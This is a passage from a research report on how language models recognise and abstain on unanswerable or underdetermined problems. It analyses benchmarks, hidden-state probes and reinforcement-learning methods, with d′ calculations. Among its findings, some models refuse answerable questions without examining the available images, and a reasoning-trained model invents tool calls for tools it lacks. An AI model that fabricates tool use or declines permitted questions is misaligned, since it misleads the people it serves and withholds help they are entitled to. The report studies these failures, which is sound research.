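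The experiment also concerns difficulty more than missing premises, since these benchmarks are meant to contain only answerable questions. One example that Mohamadi and colleagues discuss is less clearly answerable. Adrien earned $40,000 four years ago, 30% more than Lylah, and has since had a 40% rise. The problem asks for their combined salary now and says that their salaries "increased simultaneously", but not by how much Lylah's rose. DeepSeek's V3 model identified this gap and considered abstaining, then answered $99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues count this answer as wrong, but it is correct if Lylah also received a 40% rise. Some of the recorded errors may therefore reflect faulty questions rather than overconfidence.

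The experiment shows that a stated penalty is often too weak to make a post-trained model abstain. It does not show what reinforcement learning changed, because none of the 11 models is a base model.

### Frontier models in 2026

In tests by Gu and colleagues, frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of under-specified questions, though their accuracy on solvable questions was high. Some later models abstain far more often, but not always on the right questions.

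*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer in its place, and both included an option to abstain. When the right answer was available, OpenAI's Astra abstained 63.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, 0.2%. The three Claude models abstained between 36.1% and 48.5% of the time, and the two Gemini models about 6%.

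Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. Astra had the largest rise, 11.1 points, to about 74%. Its two rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.3, though a study that tested only the versions without a right answer would make it look excellent at recognising them. Sol's starting rate was so low that even a rise of 1.5 points, the smallest among the eight models, would give it a d′ of at least 0.7. However, that estimate depends on about one false abstention, and the rises were statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

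Each of these questions still has one answer, so they are not underdetermined in the sense used here. A model has to know the Arctic finding to notice that none of the options states it. Poor discrimination in this test may therefore reflect missing knowledge of the Arctic rather than poor logic.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on land change in satellite images, contains 12 questions that the available evidence cannot answer. Each model tried them three times. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained in 35. But on questions that required the model to recognise something in the imagery, where abstention counted as wrong, Astra abstained in 38.8% of attempts, compared with 4.2% for Opus 5.5 and 4.6% for GPT-6 Sol. In 95% of these abstentions, Astra had not looked at any of the images, which could have provided the answer.

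With only 12 questions, the hit rates are imprecise, but the difference in false abstentions is large. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite problem from Astra, abstaining in only 5 of the 36 attempts where the evidence was insufficient. It never abstained on the recognition questions.

Neither benchmark tested earlier checkpoints of the same models, so these results cannot show whether reinforcement learning, instruction tuning or a deliberate effort to reduce wrong answers produced a model's present behaviour. They do show that frontier models with similar hit rates can differ greatly in how well they discriminate. In the *Abstain-R1* tests, abstention did not become consistently more reliable with model size, in either instruction-tuned models or those trained with reinforcement learning.

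### What a lower hit rate leaves open

Either the disposition reading or the capability reading could explain a fall in correct abstentions after training. On the disposition reading, only the model's threshold for abstaining has risen, so false abstentions should fall too, and a change of prompt might restore many of the lost correct abstentions. On the capability reading, training has damaged the model's ability to tell underdetermined problems from solvable ones, so a prompt that restored the correct abstentions would also produce more false abstentions than before training.

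In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. This favours the disposition reading, since at least part of the ability seems to survive reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. The prompt also included an instruction to question underspecified requests, which may have made models look for gaps they would otherwise have ignored.

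Shi and colleagues' experiment could distinguish a lost capability from a changed disposition if it also recorded how often each model refused the original, answerable versions of the SUM problems before and after training. The comparison would not work for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose refusal rate on SUM and UMWP fell to zero, because a model that never abstains answers both kinds of problem whether or not it still detects the difference internally.

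## Evidence from hidden states and reasoning traces

A model that always gives an answer may still detect a missing premise while it reasons. Researchers have looked for signs of this in models' reasoning traces and hidden states. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* examined both in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Three were distilled versions of DeepSeek R1 and two came from the Qwen3 family.

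The models responded to unanswerable problems in three ways. In a correct abstention, the model answered "I don't know" or explained the flaw. In a hallucinated answer, it made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge not mentioned in the problem. In what the paper calls cognitive fixation, it used up its 10,000 tokens without reaching a conclusion, often after identifying the flaw. One such problem was to evaluate [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without a definition of ⊗.

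R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained correctly on 16.9% of the altered competition problems in SUM. It hallucinated an answer to 27.8% and ran out of tokens on the other 55.3%, so most of its failures were unfinished responses rather than hallucinated answers. On the easier word problems in UMWP, it hallucinated an answer to 53.3% and ran out of tokens on only 16.0%.

### Interrupted reasoning

To find out whether the models had noticed the flaws, the researchers interrupted failed attempts. They stopped fixated attempts at the word "wait" and hallucinated ones at paragraph breaks, then added text that made the model give its final answer at once. The models then answered "I don't know" in more than half of the fixated attempts and in what the paper calls a notable portion of the hallucinated ones.

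This test has the same weakness as pass@k if one abstention at any stopping point counts as success, as the paper's description suggests. The researchers also interrupted the model only on unanswerable problems, so they had no false-abstention rate for comparison. They did find that the model answered "I don't know" less often, and with less confidence, in failed attempts than in attempts that ended in a correct abstention. This would fit a model that has some evidence of a flaw but too little to cross its threshold for abstaining.

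The researchers also asked the model at each stopping point why the problem was unanswerable. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the explanations with a reference from GPT-4o and judged a high percentage correct for both kinds of failed attempt.

A correct explanation is harder to produce by luck than "I don't know". But the question reveals that there is a flaw, so a model that had missed it could then find it. The test shows that these models can often locate a flaw once told that one exists. Recognising an underdetermined problem also requires deciding whether there is a flaw at all. Asking the same question about the original, answerable problems would show how often the models report a flaw that isn't there.

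### Probes for answerability

A linear probe can test a model's hidden states for recognition without asking the model anything. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability, here that the problem is unanswerable. The researchers trained their probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems, using 1,000 activations from the model's reasoning on each problem. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the reasoning so far.

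The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end. Their AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 on the SUM test problems and between 0.87 and 0.97 on UMWP, which was not in their training data.

These averages include problems on which the model abstained correctly. Whether a probe also detects the flaw when the model answers anyway can be partly worked out from its F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable problems,

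F1 = 2H / (1 + H + FA),

where H and FA are the probe's own hit rate and false-alarm rate. FA cannot be negative, so H must be at least F1/(2 − F1).

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on SUM, the F1 of 0.816 implies that the probe detected at least 69% of the flawed problems. The model abstained on only 16.9% of them, so the probe detected many flaws that the final response did not report. However, the model either abstained or did not finish on 72.2% of the flawed problems, so the probe could have reached 69% without detecting a flaw in any problem that the model answered.

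The UMWP results are more informative. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B hallucinated an answer to 49.7% of the unanswerable problems, and the probe's F1 of 0.879 implies that it flagged at least 78% of all the unanswerable problems. Even if it flagged every one on which the model abstained or did not finish, it must also have flagged more than half of those with hallucinated answers.

This is good evidence that the model's processing differs when it invents a missing fact. But the probes read activations from text the model had already written. If the model writes "the problem doesn't give the price, so I'll assume $5", a probe may simply pick up that remark. Its result would then reflect the visible form of the detection-to-abstention gap that Gu and colleagues describe, rather than a hidden signal. Comparing the probes with a classifier trained on the reasoning text alone would show how much the activations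 add.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by reading the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They tested six instruction-tuned models from four families. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an average AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98. These models therefore represent some difference between answerable and unanswerable questions before they start to answer.

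### What the probes may be reading

A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may be a trace of how someone edited the problems. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore argues that high accuracy alone is not evidence of knowledge, and scores probes by how far they beat the best of four classifiers that use only features of the prompt. On factual questions, a probe of Qwen3-1.7B beat this baseline by 7.4 percentage points when predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. It beat the baseline by only 2.4 points when predicting whether the answer would be correct, which is within the variation between test runs.

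Kamiński and colleagues ran a similar control with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. On SUM, where each unanswerable problem is a slightly edited copy of an answerable one, the TF-IDF classifier's AUROC was 0.24. It probably scored so far below chance because it gives each problem the same label as its near-identical twin in the training data, which always has the opposite label. Word choice therefore cannot explain the probes' success on SUM. The probes also transferred between SUM and UMWP in both directions, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97.

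However, TF-IDF ignores word order, so it can miss clumsy sentences left by an edit, which a language model's hidden states might well reflect. Both SUM and UMWP pair ordinary problems with defective ones, so a probe could transfer between them by detecting that a problem reads oddly. Some SUM problems also have obvious faults, such as having no question, which are much easier to detect than one missing premise in a long chain.

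A stronger control would edit the answerable problems too. If the four-runner race also stated that Ana finished before Carla, deleting that statement would leave the answer fixed, because the other premises already imply it, while deleting "Carla finished before Dev" would make the puzzle underdetermined. A probe that separated many such pairs would have to detect what the premises determine, or at least which runners they connect.

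Other tests by Kamiński and colleagues suggest that the signal is not a general indicator of whether the model has enough information. They built conversations in which the user reveals one condition of a task at a time, and checked whether probes trained on single questions could detect when the model had enough information to answer. At the middle and late layers, where these probes normally work best, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models.

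Probes trained on the conversations themselves did better, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86 in comparisons between conversations at the same turn. But a TF-IDF classifier given only the user's messages reached 0.79. The hidden states contained the relevant information, but there was no sign that the probes captured more than the user's words did.

It also remains unclear whether models represent a missing premise in the same way as a fact that nobody knows. Probes trained on SelfAware, which contains questions about such unknown facts, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that word choice could predict, the score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, but they leave the question open.

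### From signal to answer

A model can contain information that it never uses. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested this in three older instruction-tuned models, which had to answer questions from a passage that sometimes lacked the answer. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that mentioned the question might be unanswerable.

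The hint changed the models' behaviour much more than it changed probe performance. On Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, it raised Flan-UL2's F1 for identifying unanswerable questions from 13.8% to 83.9%. The F1 of a probe on the model's last layer was 87.3% without the hint and 87.9% with it. The disposition reading predicts this pattern, since the probe could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions under both prompts, but the model acted on the distinction reliably only with the hint. The hint also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 7.1 percentage points across models and datasets.

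Slobodkin and colleagues then erased the signal from Flan-UL2's hidden state as the model began its answer, so that no linear probe could recover whether the question was answerable. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the model's own F1 for identifying unanswerable questions fell from 50.1% to 31.2%. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure had some other effects. The larger drop in F1 still suggests that the model was using the signal to some extent, though the experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

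*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* used its probes to intervene during reasoning. When the predicted probability that a problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, the system inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if the model's reasoning depended on anything unspecified. The system also ended the reasoning early. The next table gives the results on SUM, including a version that ended the reasoning early without the inserted text.

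| Model | Abstention, original (%) | Abstention, early exit only (%) | Abstention, full method (%) | Accuracy on answerable problems, original → full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 26.1 | 60.9 | 61.97 → 60.92 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 43.5 | 73.9 | 69.72 → 67.25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 46.8 | 74.3 | 70.42 → 67.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 59.2 | 75.3 | 60.92 → 61.62 |
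| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 63.0 | 78.2 | 66.55 → 65.03 |

The gains are large for a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, and at least 83% of the abstentions still came with a correct explanation. But much of the improvement depends on the instruction, which tells the model where the flaw may be. The early exit alone raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate by 9 points, while the full method raised it by 44. Inserting the same instruction at random points, or in every problem, would show how much the probe contributes.

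Accuracy on answerable problems stayed nearly constant, which suggests that the instruction did not make the models abstain indiscriminately. However, the models could still have started abstaining on many answerable problems that they had previously failed. R1-Distill-Llama-8B originally failed on 38% of the answerable problems, and it could have abstained on all of these without lowering its accuracy.

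A simple prompt may work as well as a probe. Kamiński and colleagues built a gate that replaced the model's answer with an abstention whenever a probe, trained on other kinds of question, classified the question as unanswerable. Across four models, the gate raised the share of questions handled correctly from 32–43% to 52–61%. A one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate did better than the gate in every model, with 58–66% handled correctly.

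The gate's weakness was its threshold. Kamiński and colleagues analysed this in two models, where the gate fired on 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and on none of the SQuAD questions. Yet in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, the probe ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance. A signal can therefore distinguish unanswerable from answerable questions of a new type and still produce poor decisions about them.

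Kazei's experiments show why steering a model towards abstention is weak evidence that it can recognise underdetermined problems. Adding a suitable direction to Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state turned most of its wrong answers into replies that opened like refusals, but only about a third of these became complete refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without adding the direction, produced complete refusals at the same rate. The direction seems to control how the reply begins, which the model could learn without being able to recognise when a refusal is appropriate.

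### Can training damage the distinction?

If reinforcement learning only raised the threshold for abstaining, the model's internal distinction between underdetermined and answerable problems should survive. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) argue that training for reasoning can disrupt a model's internal representations. They gave models tasks that required an unavailable tool, such as one that looks up restaurant addresses. The restaurant has a definite address, so the problem is not underdetermined, but the model should likewise say what it lacks instead of inventing it.

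Yin and colleagues wrote requests for 296 tools and tested each request with no tools available and with only an irrelevant one. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on synthetic tool-use tasks.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tools (%) | Hallucination, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
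| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Hallucination also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on grade-school mathematics, so the effect does not depend on practice with tools. They conclude that the increase is linked to reasoning more than to reinforcement learning in general. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate reasoning, because the model trained with reasoning also learned much more of the task.

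Yin and colleagues looked for a cause with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs in their hidden states. A value of 1 means the arrangements are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. After the mathematics training, CKA between the old and new models stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. They call this a collapse of tool representations.

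"Collapse" overstates this result. CKA measures how much representations have changed, and a network could rearrange its hidden states while still separating available tools from unavailable ones. The asymmetry also did not appear in the other training run, on tool use, where CKA fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers for both tool tasks and mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a complete causal account.

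They also trained linear classifiers to separate correct from hallucinated responses, using the activations of the model trained on mathematics. At the best layers, the classifiers were about 64% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. Without the same measurement from before training, this result cannot show whether the model lost some of its ability to distinguish the two.

The test contains no requests for which the right tool is available, so a lower threshold for using tools could explain much of the behaviour. When Yin and colleagues later trained the model to prefer honest responses, its hallucination rate without tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its reward on tool-use tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. An explicit instruction not to use unlisted tools lowered the hallucination rate only to 87.5%, so if Ravikumar is right that rewarding definite answers teaches a general habit of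 answering, the habit is hard to override.

Damage to the network also cannot explain all the differences that Yin and colleagues observed. Users can switch Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on or off without changing its weights. When an irrelevant tool was available, the model hallucinated on 36.2% of requests with reasoning off and 56.8% with it on.

### Tracing the signal back to the base model

All the models in these answerability and tool-use experiments had gone through instruction tuning or training on reasoning, so a successful probe cannot show whether the signal came from pretraining or from later training. The disposition reading requires the signal to exist before reinforcement learning. If the base model already had the signal, reinforcement learning could only have made the model use it more.

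*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained probes on a base model's hidden states to predict its answers about people and other entities, then applied the same probes to the instruction-tuned version. A researcher could adapt this design to underdetermined problems by training a probe on a base model's hidden states for pairs of complete and incomplete puzzles, then testing it on new pairs in the base model and in each later checkpoint.

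If the probe stayed equally accurate throughout training while abstentions rose, training probably linked a signal the model already had to its answers. If the probe worked on the base model but failed on a later checkpoint, the signal might have been lost or only moved to a different direction in the hidden states. Training a new probe on that checkpoint would distinguish these two possibilities.

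If no probe could identify underdetermined problems from the base model's hidden states, but a newly trained probe could after reinforcement learning, that would support the capability reading. But a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, which is why Slobodkin and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound. A base model may also not distinguish these problems until it starts to reason, so the comparison should include hidden states from its written reasoning as well as from the prompt.

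## Training on underdetermined problems

A model that detects a missing premise but answers anyway may only need an incentive to abstain. Several research groups have added underdetermined problems to reinforcement learning and rewarded models for abstaining on them. These models abstain much more often after training, but in some cases false abstentions also increase.

### Adding SUM problems to mathematics training

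Shi and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning almost eliminated refusals. They then repeated the training, replacing 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the 40,007 ordinary problems with altered ones from SUM. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an ordinary problem or for "I don't know" on an altered one, and 0 for anything else, so a false abstention received the same reward as a wrong answer.

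When SUM problems made up 10% of the training data, three of the four models learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of the UMWP word problems and 1% of the factual questions in SelfAware after standard training, and on 81% and 94% after training with SUM.

| Model trained with 10% SUM | Abstention, SUM test | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | GSM8K accuracy, standard → with SUM |
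|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 81% | 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 85% | 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75% | 79% | 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1% | 4% | 35% | 80% → 80% |

Shi and colleagues do not report false abstentions, but abstaining on an answerable problem counts as an error, so the false-abstention rate cannot exceed the error rate. Qwen2.5-7B solved 88% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, so it abstained on at most 12%. If GSM8K is comparable to UMWP, which also consists of simple word problems, a hit rate of 81% and a false-abstention rate of at most 12% give a d′ of at least 2.05. The model was therefore far more selective than one that had only learned to abstain often.

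The limit is much looser for hard problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the same model's accuracy was 23%, so up to 77% of its responses could have been abstentions. The reward makes some false abstentions likely on such problems, because a model that would get 23% of them right gets more reward by abstaining once it estimates the chance of a missing premise at above 19%, by the earlier formula, a/(1 + a).

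The results also do not show how much discrimination improved. After standard training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of UMWP and on somewhere between 0% and 10% of GSM8K. Given those figures, the model could have had either no discrimination at all or very good discrimination hidden by a high threshold for abstaining.

None of the training questions was factual, so Shi and colleagues argue from the SelfAware results that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge instead of picking up surface heuristics. However, they tested the models on only the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware. According to Liang and colleagues, the collection also has 2,337 answerable questions, selected for their similarity to the unanswerable ones. A model that declined every question outside mathematics would have scored 100% on the unanswerable questions. Testing Qwen2.5-7B on the answerable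 ones would show whether it did something similar.

Larger shares of SUM raised abstention further but made some models less accurate on answerable questions. With a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of the unanswerable questions on average, but its average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed between 50% and 53% at every share. A lower threshold for abstaining would produce such losses, but so would training on half as many ordinary problems, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

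### The model that did not learn

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smallest of the four models, seems to have the capacity to recognise missing information, although it still abstained on only 1% of the SUM test after training with a 10% share. With a 30% share, its average abstention rate across the three unanswerable sets rose to about 90%, while its average accuracy on answerable problems was about 49%, the same as after standard training. If it had abstained on 90% of problems regardless of content, it could have answered at most 10% of the answerable problems correctly.

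The small model could therefore learn to abstain selectively. Its size, its specialisation in mathematics and its limit of 3,000 tokens per response (the other models had 8,000) were the same in both runs, so none of them is enough to explain the failure at 10%.

A better explanation is that the model produced too few abstentions to reinforce. Shi and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with one response per problem and 1,024 problems per step. PPO compares each reward with a second network's prediction, so it can reinforce a single abstention without comparing it with other responses to the same problem, but the model must first produce one. If it abstained on one SUM problem in 1,000, a training mix with 10% SUM problems would yield about 20 rewarded abstentions among the more than 200,000 responses of the whole run. A mix with 30% would yield about 61, and fewer ordinary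 problems would be rewarding the model for answering.

The learning curves fit this explanation. Both instruction-tuned models, whose earlier training probably included refusals, often stopped improving within 50 steps. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, took 100 to 150 steps. The curve for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was almost flat with a 10% share and rose steeply with 30%, as one would expect if each rewarded abstention makes the next more likely.

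Incentives may also have contributed. When SUM makes up 10% of the training problems, a model with 49% accuracy earns an average reward of 0.44 by always answering and 0.10 by always abstaining. At 30%, it earns 0.34 and 0.30, so a model that at first abstains too broadly loses much less. One could separate the two explanations by teaching the model the abstention phrase before training it with a 10% share of SUM. If abstentions had merely been too rare, the model should then learn when to abstain. If the incentive was the obstacle, it would probably stop abstaining before it learned this.

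### A verdict before the solution

Gu and colleagues designed Judge-Then-Solve to stop models from assuming a value for a premise they have noticed is missing. The model must begin with a short audit of what the question provides and what it leaves out, ending with the word "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If the verdict is "ANSWERABLE", the model solves the problem. If it is "UNANSWERABLE", the model has to stop reasoning and decline.

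In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question is how many slices remain. According to the audit, the total number of slices is missing, so the fractions can't be converted into slices.

The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 1,091 written examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that has four parts:

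- **Format:** 1 point for following the required structure.
- **Consistency:** 1 point if the final response matches the verdict.
- **Task:** 1 point for a correct answer or a correct abstention, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for a false abstention.
- **Length:** up to 0.1 points either way, only for failures. It favours shorter failures on under-specified questions and longer ones on answerable questions.

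A comparison model, trained with "plain RL", received only the task reward. Judge-Then-Solve and plain RL make abstention worthwhile at the same level of confidence, because the points for format and consistency are available whether the model answers or abstains. With a task reward of −1 for false abstentions, a model that solves a share *a* of answerable problems should abstain once the probability of a missing premise exceeds (1 + *a*)/(2 + *a*), or about 66% when *a* is 90%. If Judge-Then-Solve produces more abstentions, the cause is more likely to be the fine-tuning or the compulsory verdict than the task reward.

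Gu and colleagues trained two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on mostly mathematical questions with and without missing premises. They also prompted the untrained versions to check first whether any necessary information was missing and to say so if it was. The tests combined held-out questions from the training collection with history, mathematics, science and medical questions from AbstentionBench.

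| Model and method | Detects the gap (%) | Abstains, under-specified (%) | Abstains, answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untrained | 45.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek, plain RL | 64.7 | 52.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek, prompt only | 56.5 | 52.7 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 52.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, plain RL | 69.4 | 63.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 72.8 | 65.8 | 1.2 |
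| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 5.3 |

The prompt did about as well as plain RL. For DeepSeek, the hit rates were identical and the false-abstention rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. This favours the disposition reading, because the untrained model could already do on request what plain RL trained it to do.

Plain RL on DeepSeek also had many abstentions to reinforce from the start. If the model abstained on 18.6% of attempts at every under-specified question, about 81% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one abstention. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not have this advantage.

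With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained on over 99% of the gaps they detected, compared with 81% and 92% after plain RL. Gu and colleagues conclude that the method closes the detection-to-abstention gap, but the format almost guarantees this result, since a model must write "UNANSWERABLE" before abstaining and must abstain after writing it. For DeepSeek, the rise in detection is more informative. If DeepSeek had abstained on every gap it detected after plain RL, its hit rate would have reached only 64.7%, so at least two-thirds of Judge-Then-Solve's advantage over plain RL came from detecting more gaps.

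That conclusion is less certain for Qwen, because the paper gives two detection rates for it after plain RL, 77.8% in the text and 69.4% in the main results table. Judge-Then-Solve raised detection by 3.5 points if the table is right, but lowered it by 4.9 points if the text is right. In the second case, the whole gain in abstention came from the model acting more often on gaps it had noticed.

More detections can also mean more false alarms. A compulsory verdict makes the model decide whether information is missing, even on questions where it might otherwise have raised no doubt. DeepSeek abstained on 7.6% of answerable questions with Judge-Then-Solve, about 13 times as often as after plain RL.

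The drop in correct answers is probably larger than it first appears. Reported correctness fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. These figures seem to cover only the questions that a model attempted, because Qwen after fine-tuning alone scored 89.0% although it answered only 76.8% of the questions. If so, the share of all answerable questions answered correctly fell to about 80% for DeepSeek and about 88% for Qwen.

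The method also saves computation by shortening average responses to under-specified questions from over 2,600 tokens to about 350 in both models. Gu and colleagues argue that a small loss on answerable questions is worth accepting where unsupported answers can do harm, as in medicine. That is a reasonable argument about how readily a model should abstain, and it would hold whether or not training had improved the model's ability to recognise under-specified questions.

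### Threshold or discrimination

Gu and colleagues do not report d′, so the values in the next table were calculated for this report from their hit and false-abstention rates. The criterion, c, is lower when a model abstains more readily.

| Method | DeepSeek: d′ | DeepSeek: c | Qwen: d′ | Qwen: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 2.58 | 1.22 | 2.67 | 0.99 |
| Prompt only | 2.72 | 1.29 | 2.66 | 0.93 |
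| Judge-Then-Solve | 2.63 | 0.12 | 2.21 | 0.51 |

For DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve raised the hit rate by 36 percentage points over plain RL, but d′ barely changed. For Qwen, d′ fell. The criterion dropped in both models, so the results look more like a moved threshold than better discrimination. Two intermediate versions of the training fit this pattern. Reinforcement learning in the Judge-Then-Solve format without the length reward gave a d′ of 2.39 for DeepSeek and 2.20 for Qwen. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the length reward but without the format gave 2.28 and 2.65.

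A change of threshold can by itself raise or lower d′ if the evidence for a missing premise varies more among one kind of question than the other. The difference in log-odds between the hit rate and the false-abstention rate is a useful check, because a shift common to both rates should leave it roughly constant. For DeepSeek, this difference is 5.2 after plain RL and 4.5 with Judge-Then-Solve. For Qwen, it is 5.2 and 3.8. On this measure too, Judge-Then-Solve does not improve discrimination and may reduce it.

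Small differences in the table mean little. DeepSeek's d′ is higher with the prompt than after plain RL only because it abstained on 0.4% of answerable questions instead of 0.6%. Each training method had a single run, so another run might have given a different ranking. The figures also pool mathematics with history and medicine, so better discrimination in one subject could offset worse discrimination in another.

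The untrained models' d′ can't be calculated exactly because their false-abstention rates round to zero. A rate of 0.05%, the highest that would round to zero, gives a d′ of 2.40 for DeepSeek and 2.49 for Qwen, and any lower rate gives a higher d′. These lower bounds depend on very few responses, but they give little reason to think the untrained models discriminated much worse than the trained ones. However, both untrained models had already gone through reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't show whether their base models could make the distinction.

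Training on problems with missing premises did not seem to harm ordinary problem-solving. On 450 problems from Omni-MATH, plain RL raised Qwen's pass@8 from 86.44% to 86.89% and DeepSeek's from 76.67% to 77.78%, gains of two and five problems. In sampled solutions, instances of unproductive hesitation, as judged by a language model, fell by 40% for Qwen and 28% for DeepSeek. The training may therefore have taught the models to commit sooner to answers as well as abstentions.

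### Rewarding the right explanation

Liang and colleagues made part of the reward for abstaining depend on the model's explanation. On unanswerable questions, the model earned 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identified the defect in the question, which a small language model judged by comparing the explanation with a reference. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Following the required format earned another point on both kinds of question.

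Abstain-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that was fine-tuned on 4,600 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then trained with reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% unanswerable problems. It abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable test questions, compared with 9.4% for the starting model. In one of those questions, a new varnish dries faster than an old one, but the problem gives neither drying time. Abstain-R1 declined to answer and named the missing quantities, while other models sometimes invented times and subtracted them.

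The next table compares variants of the same 3-billion-parameter model. The d′ values are again new calculations from the published rates.

| Variant | Hits (%) | False abstentions (%) | d′ | Abstains and explains correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4 | 18.8 | −0.43 | 0.6 |
| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 23.2 | 0.96 | 44.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 0.99 | 37.0 |
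| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 12.5 | 1.54 | 8.5 |
| Both, no reward for explanations | 64.5 | 17.2 | 1.32 | 50.2 |
| Both, no penalty for false abstentions | 82.4 | 36.2 | 1.28 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 20.4 | 1.30 | 55.1 |

The untrained model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so its d′ is negative. The required format may have understated its ability, if it sometimes pointed out missing information without writing "I don't know" in the right place. Training raised correct abstentions by almost 59 percentage points and false abstentions by only 1.6. Shifting the abstention threshold equally for both kinds of question would not produce that difference.

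But five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised d′ about four-fifths as much as training did. Most of the improvement over the plain prompt therefore came from behaviour that the untrained model could already produce once shown examples. The remaining difference, between 0.96 and 1.30, suggests that training added something. The evidence is weak, however, because halving the penalty for false abstentions lowered d′ from 1.30 to 1.10, and there is no obvious reason why a smaller penalty should make a model discriminate less well.

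Removing that penalty altogether is a clearer example of moving the threshold. Hits rose to 82.4% and false abstentions to 36.2%, while d′ stayed almost the same. A developer who looked only at unanswerable questions would choose this version, although its accuracy on answerable questions was 46.1%, against 57.2% for Abstain-R1.

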